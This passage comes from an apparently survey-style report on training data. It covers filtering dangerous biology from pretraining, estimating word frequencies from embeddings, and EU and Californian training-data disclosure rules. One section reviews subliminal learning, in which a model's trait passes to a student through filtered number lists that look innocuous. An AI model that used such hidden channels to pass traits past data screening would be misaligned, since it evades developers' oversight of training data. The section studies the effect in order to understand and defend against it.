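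Persona vectors have limits as a screening tool. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which scores training texts on eight traits, notes that such a screen can't flag a problem nobody thought to include. Fine-tuning also moves hidden states in a common direction regardless of the trait. In an experiment in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), this shared movement made up about half the length of the shifts in 24 fine-tuned models. Even with the shared movement removed, traits that are opposites in behaviour did not have opposite directions. A shift towards "sycophantic" may therefore partly reflect fine-tuning in general, and a low score for rudeness doesn't show that the text teaches politeness.

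### What filtering pretraining data achieves

Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed, but abilities the model never learned in pretraining are harder to bring out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter searched for key terms and did not use the model's vectors. A language model listed the terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and the filter flagged pretraining documents that contained at least two of them. The strict version removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the pretraining text. A milder version, used for the last stage of training, kept the flagged documents that a small text classifier labeled harmless. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, because the researchers repeated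 a little of the remaining text to replace what they had removed.

They also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that shows no options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects were about the same as the unfiltered model's. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the filtered-out material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

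Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt, for instance from a web search. Adding a safeguard that disrupts hidden states on dangerous topics helped, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with dangerous passages in the prompt. Adding false biology to the training text gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

In later work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, the effect on medical text was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in training compute. They used sparse features only to label examples, then trained a classifier that needs little compute on those examples to do the filtering. According to a review of later studies in *DETER* (2026),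 this kind of filtering works less well if it starts late in training.

Embedding-based scores would have to match these results, and no study described here has tested persona vectors in this way. Computation is also an obstacle. Running a text through a model takes about a third as much computation as training the model on it, so scoring a whole corpus with a model of the same size would add roughly a third to the total for the training run. The text classifier in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1%. A smaller scoring model would reduce the computation, as would following Rathi and Radford and using the vectors only to train a classifier.

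Companies filter pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers of leading models had not published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal information, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

### Subliminal learning

Training text can change a model's behaviour even when a perfect reader would find nothing in it to remove. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

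Their explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its score for "owl" is a, and its score for a certain number is a + b. Teaching it to prefer owls raises a by 1, which also raises the number's score by 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match the number's score. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so each rises by 0.5, and so does the score for "owl". If the student were a different model, its score for the number might be b − a. Matching the same increase would then raise b by 0.5 and lower a by 0.5, making "owl" less likely.

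Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition with Pythia and OLMo models, including the PolyPythias with their different seeds and data orders. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The last column covers only the students that chose the teacher's animal more often than every control did:

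| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| one Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen, for three animals. It also finds that a trait passes to the student only if adding a vector to the hidden states can produce that trait. The lack of transfer need not conflict with the results of Tang and colleagues, who trained thousands of small students with many settings and looked for any that beat the controls.

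Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia by training all the weights with plain gradient descent.

How often each number appears may carry part of the trait. The same team replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a list. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A developer could in principle notice the unusual number frequencies by comparing them with the untuned model's, but that wouldn't reveal which animal the teacher preferred.

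Hidden states might reveal more than the text does, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing methods for finding or blocking such transfer require knowing the trait beforehand. Testing the student only for that trait may not be enough either, because in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also picked up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each piece of training text and avoid text from models with suspected faults, especially those that share starting weights with the model being trained.

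### How often should a fact appear?

Before training, a developer could also count co-occurrences in the planned batches, identify the relations that fall below the thresholds Merullo and colleagues found, and add text about them.

The thresholds are not yet reliable for this, because they come from correlations in only three models, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether adding text makes a relation linear. If the variety of the sentences matters, repeating one sentence a thousand times might have little effect.

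How something is mentioned can also matter more than how often. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on synthetic documents that described bears as people's favourite animal. Moving these statements from the end of each document to the start barely changed the teachers' preference for bears, but they passed on much less of it to student models. Both versions contained the same number of statements, though the experiment tested preferences rather than facts.

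Researchers could test the thresholds directly with invented facts. They could make up several relations with 100 pairs of names each and add each pair to the training text 250, 1,000 or 4,000 times, using varied sentences for some relations and identical ones for others. Even at 4,000 mentions per pair, a relation would take only about 40 million tokens at 100 tokens per passage, or 0.02% of a run the size of Bordt and Pawelczyk's. If the relations became linear at about the same count across several seeds and kinds of sentence, developers could use that count as a target for models of that size.

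## Inferring and disclosing what a model was trained on

Most open-weights models come without their training text. Their vectors partly reflect how often words occurred in that text, so an outsider can try to estimate the word counts from the vectors. The estimates so far are rough, and researchers can check them properly only on models whose training text is public.

### Estimating how often a name occurred

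Merullo and colleagues tried this with linear relational embeddings (LREs), linear formulas that map one name in a fact to the other. They trained a regression that uses how well an LRE works to estimate how often names occur in the training text. For the fact that John Lennon was a lead singer of the Beatles, it estimates either how often "The Beatles" occurs or how often the two names occur together.

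The regression is a random forest, which averages the estimates of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts facts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the causality score is above 0.8, and predicts the average count of the known facts with the same answers. The forest used the LRE's faithfulness and causality scores and two ordinary measures, the model's log-probability for the right answer and its accuracy on the question. For comparison, the researchers trained another forest on the ordinary measures alone.

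Names in the same relation tend to have similar counts, so a forest could do well just by recognising the relation. The researchers therefore tested each forest on a relation it hadn't trained on, with no names in common. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

With the LRE scores, about 70% of the estimates for objects such as "The Beatles" were correct for OLMo-7B, roughly 30 percentage points more than without them. The average error was a factor of about 8 with the scores and 67 without.

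To use the method on a model with secret training text, one has to train the forest on a different model. Merullo and colleagues tested this with OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose training texts are both public. These are the shares of correct estimates:

| Estimate | Forest trained on | Tested on | With LRE scores | Output probabilities and accuracy only | Always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
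| object | OLMo | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| object | GPT-J | OLMo | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| subject and object together | OLMo | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| subject and object together | GPT-J | OLMo | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The object estimates transferred well from OLMo to GPT-J. From GPT-J to OLMo, the gain over guessing was only 8 points, with a standard deviation of 12 points or more. The estimates for pairs of names look better but are less informative, because most pairs have similar counts and guessing the mean already works more than half the time. Even within OLMo, the name-pair estimates barely beat that baseline.

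The errors can be very large. In GPT-J's training text, "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times. When the researchers measured the LRE on the fact that she is Prince William's mother, the forest estimated 5,826 occurrences, which counts as correct. When they used Prince Harry instead, it estimated 131, which is 207 times too low. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 874, still 31 times too low. For the constellation Boötes, the forest estimated 974,550 occurrences, but the true count was 2,817. Estimates were better for relations similar to those in the forest's training data, such as those about countries.

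Transfer also requires knowing the total amount of training text. If one model was trained on ten times as many tokens as another, a name with the same share of the text occurs ten times as often, so Merullo and colleagues scaled their estimates by the ratio of the two models' totals. An outsider who doesn't know the total can at best estimate a name's share of the text.

### Tokens that training barely touched

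Tokens that hardly occur in the training text are easier to identify. They exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller sample of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. If a username appears many times in the sample and the developers then leave those pages out of the training text, the model has a token for the name but almost no examples to learn it from.

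*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a way to find such under-trained tokens from a model's weights. If the model has separate input embeddings and readout, the input row of a token absent from the training data either keeps its starting length, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. The tokens with the shortest rows are therefore the most likely to be under-trained.

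With tied embeddings, training keeps pushing the rows of tokens that are never the target away from the hidden states, so all such rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo find this direction by averaging the rows of tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders. If u is this average and w is another token's row, the token's score is the cosine distance

1 − (w · u) / (‖w‖ ‖u‖)

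Suppose two placeholders have the rows (−1, −3) and (−3, −1), so that u is (−2, −2). A token with the row (−1, −1) has a distance of 0 and is probably under-trained, while one with the row (3, −3) has a distance of 1 and probably isn't.

The two researchers then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. In OLMo 7B, testing only the top 2% confirmed 175 of the 191 tokens that testing the whole vocabulary confirmed. The scores also correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

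The number of under-trained tokens in a model hints at whether its training data differed from the text used to build its tokenizer. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the Pile, which was also used to build their tokenizer, and only 10 and 14 of the 993 tokens tested were under-trained. OLMo has the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it had more than ten times as many under-trained tokens. However, large vocabularies also tend to contain more unused tokens, so a high number alone isn't enough to show that the two sets of text differed.

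When a model gets one of these tokens as input, it starts from a vector that training has hardly connected with any text. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o could not repeat many of these tokens. Some models wrote a different string and then failed to distinguish it from the original, and others produced repetitive text. Such failures can also be evidence of a model's origins. One of Mistral's closed models could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits a leak suggesting that Mistral had built it from Llama 2.

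The method depends on training settings that developers often don't document. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so the input rows of absent tokens did not shrink. Land and Bartolo had to use the readout instead. Pythia's training code applied weight decay only to rows in use, but its under-trained rows were still short enough to find.

A token's presence in the vocabulary is also weak evidence about the corpus. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a code model, is public, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single Java document that repeats a string of dummy text. Several Swiss German tokens came from one list of solutions to a word game.

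### Newer open-weights models

In *gpt-oss*, OpenAI describes the training data of its open-weights models as trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". The models use nearly the same tokenizer as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so their embedding table also gives clues about closed models.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 forum post, lists the tokens whose embedding rows have the largest norms. Many of those outside the basic English character set are phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. The author asked GPT-5 to translate about 50 Chinese tokens, four times each. GPT-5 got over a third right every time and a similar number wrong every time. Each phrase is a single token, so the model can't work out its meaning from the characters. A correct translation therefore suggests that the token occurred in training.

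This evidence doesn't show where the text came from. Tokens with more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, were recognised more often (rank correlation 0.448). But GitHub has both spam pages containing these phrases and lists of phrases for moderators to block. The author notes that the phrases with more results may be more common everywhere. A reader of the post objected that the length of an embedding row depends on many factors, including how the developer applied weight decay and whether the embeddings are tied. The translations are therefore better evidence than the lengths.

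*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) estimates how much of a model's Chinese training data is polluted from the tokenizer's vocabulary. BPE adds frequent strings first, so a token's number in the vocabulary indicates roughly how common it was. In GPT-2, these numbers have a rank correlation of −0.725 with token frequencies in a public web corpus, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). The 2025 paper estimates that 2% to 3% of the Chinese text in mC4, an open corpus, is polluted with spam. It also gives an estimate for GPT-4o, but the researchers had no true figure to compare it with. The token numbers also reflect the text used to build the tokenizer, which may have more spam than the text the model trained on.

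A study from November 2026 shows how much the accuracy of frequency estimates can vary. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) looks at tokens for single bytes, which models use to spell out characters that have no token of their own. It estimates each byte's frequency by comparing the length of its embedding row with the lengths of other tokens' rows. These are its median estimates for bytes used in non-English characters, next to estimates from text samples:

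| Model | Estimate from embeddings | Estimate from text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 1 token in 28,000 | 1 in 25,000 | factor of 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 49,000 | factor of 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 49,000 | factor of 52 |
| MiniCPM5 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 11,000 | factor of 60 |

The large errors arise because rows get longer with frequency only up to a point and then get shorter, so two tokens can have rows of the same length although one is far more common. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found the same curve in OLMo-1B's readout early in training, with a peak at about 10,000 occurrences. The lengths of the model's separate input rows had hardly changed after 20 billion tokens of training, so at that stage they gave almost no information about frequency.

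Using the readout instead would help with some models. Among the high bytes, the rank correlation between readout row length and frequency was 0.55 in both Qwen models and 0.64 in MiniCPM5, but only 0.06 in MiniMax. An outsider therefore needs some tokens of known frequency to tell which matrix to use, and if the model's training data is secret, even those frequencies have to be estimated.

### What an outsider needs for each analysis

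Some analyses need only the finished weights, while others need nearly everything the developer had:

| Analysis | Checkpoints | Searchable training text | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| find under-trained tokens | no | no | no |
| estimate counts from LREs | no | only for the model used to train the regression | no |
| compare vectors during training | yes | no, any suitable text will do | no |
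| compare a finished model's vectors with corpus counts | no | yes | no |
| compare each checkpoint with the text up to that point | yes | yes | yes |
| trace a change to documents in a single pass | yes | yes | yes |
| edit the data and repeat part of a run | yes, with the optimiser state | yes | yes |

All of them require access to the weights. Pythia and OLMo also provide checkpoints, text and data order. Anyone can download Pythia's corpus as tokens in training order. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used this version to count every token and found that 50,063 of the 50,277 vocabulary entries occur at least once.

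Olmo 3's checkpoints and text mixes are public too, apart from the text of some PDFs. GPT-J's training text is public but its batches aren't, so an outsider can compare the finished model with document counts but can't connect a training step with its text. For gpt-oss and Gemma, only the weights are public, so an outsider has to guess the counts.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the official form, which covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use. *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items about training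 data that developers must post on their websites.

| Information | EU summary | California |
|---|---|---|
| amount of text | one of three ranges | number of data points, which may be a range |
| datasets | names of large public ones, and of private ones if publicly known | sources or owners |
| websites | the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, with a lower limit for small companies | no separate item |
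| share of each source in the mix | no | no |
| individual works | no | not expressly |
| AI-generated text | which models produced it | whether the developer used any |
| dates | when collection took place | when collection took place and when the developer first used the datasets |
| checkpoints, data order or a searchable corpus | no | no |

Neither law therefore gives researchers enough to repeat an analysis that depends on counts. The middle range for text in the EU form runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which is too broad for scaling Merullo and colleagues' estimates. Pythia, with 300 billion tokens, and the first OLMo models, with at least 2 trillion, would both fall in it. California's date of first use is the closest either law comes to disclosing data order, but it applies to whole datasets. A researcher studying checkpoints needs to know which text was in each batch.

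The EU's questions about AI-generated text may be more useful. In the summary, providers have to name any model on the market that produced training text and give some information about other models, including their own unreleased ones. Subliminal learning is strongest when one model trains on the output of another with the same starting weights, so a researcher could use the summary to choose which pairs of models to test for shared traits, but would still not know which documents came from which model.

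Both laws are in force. The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out a work-by-work check of the training data.

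California's disclosure requirement took effect on 1 January 2026. The law sets no penalty, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Some published disclosures are very general. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives about 2018 as the start of collection.

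xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued to block the law. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the company appealed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, so the constitutional questions may stay open for some time.

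### Why developers withhold the data

The most common reason for not disclosing training data is competition. xAI told the court that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good training data, and that California's law on sharing it would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. xAI also says that the law is too vague, forces the company to speak and takes its property without compensation.

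California replies that it asks only for high-level facts about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where their biases may come from. It also says that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In March, the judge similarly faulted the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. In a brief described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that large technology companies control most of the information about how their systems work, and that the law does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech.

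The Commission tries to protect trade secrets by asking for more detail about some sources than others. Providers have to say little about licensed data, because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts, and more about public datasets. They don't have to reveal the exact mix of data. The argument for secrecy is probably strongest for the mix, since a rival could copy it, but researchers need it too, because a list of websites doesn't show how many times a model trained on each page.

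Another reason not to disclose training data is that doing so can be impractical. AB 412, a bill that California lawmakers were considering in June 2026, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this is practically impossible because the necessary information often doesn't exist. This is a good objection to requiring a list of works and their copyright status, but a weaker objection to releasing data order or counts, which a developer can compute without knowing who owns each text.

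Developers could also keep the text private but answer questions about it. The Commission already recommends that they tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular website. If they also reported how many training sequences contain pairs such as "France" and "Paris", outsiders could compare those counts with the model's LREs. Neither law requires this, and outsiders would need a way to check the developer's numbers.
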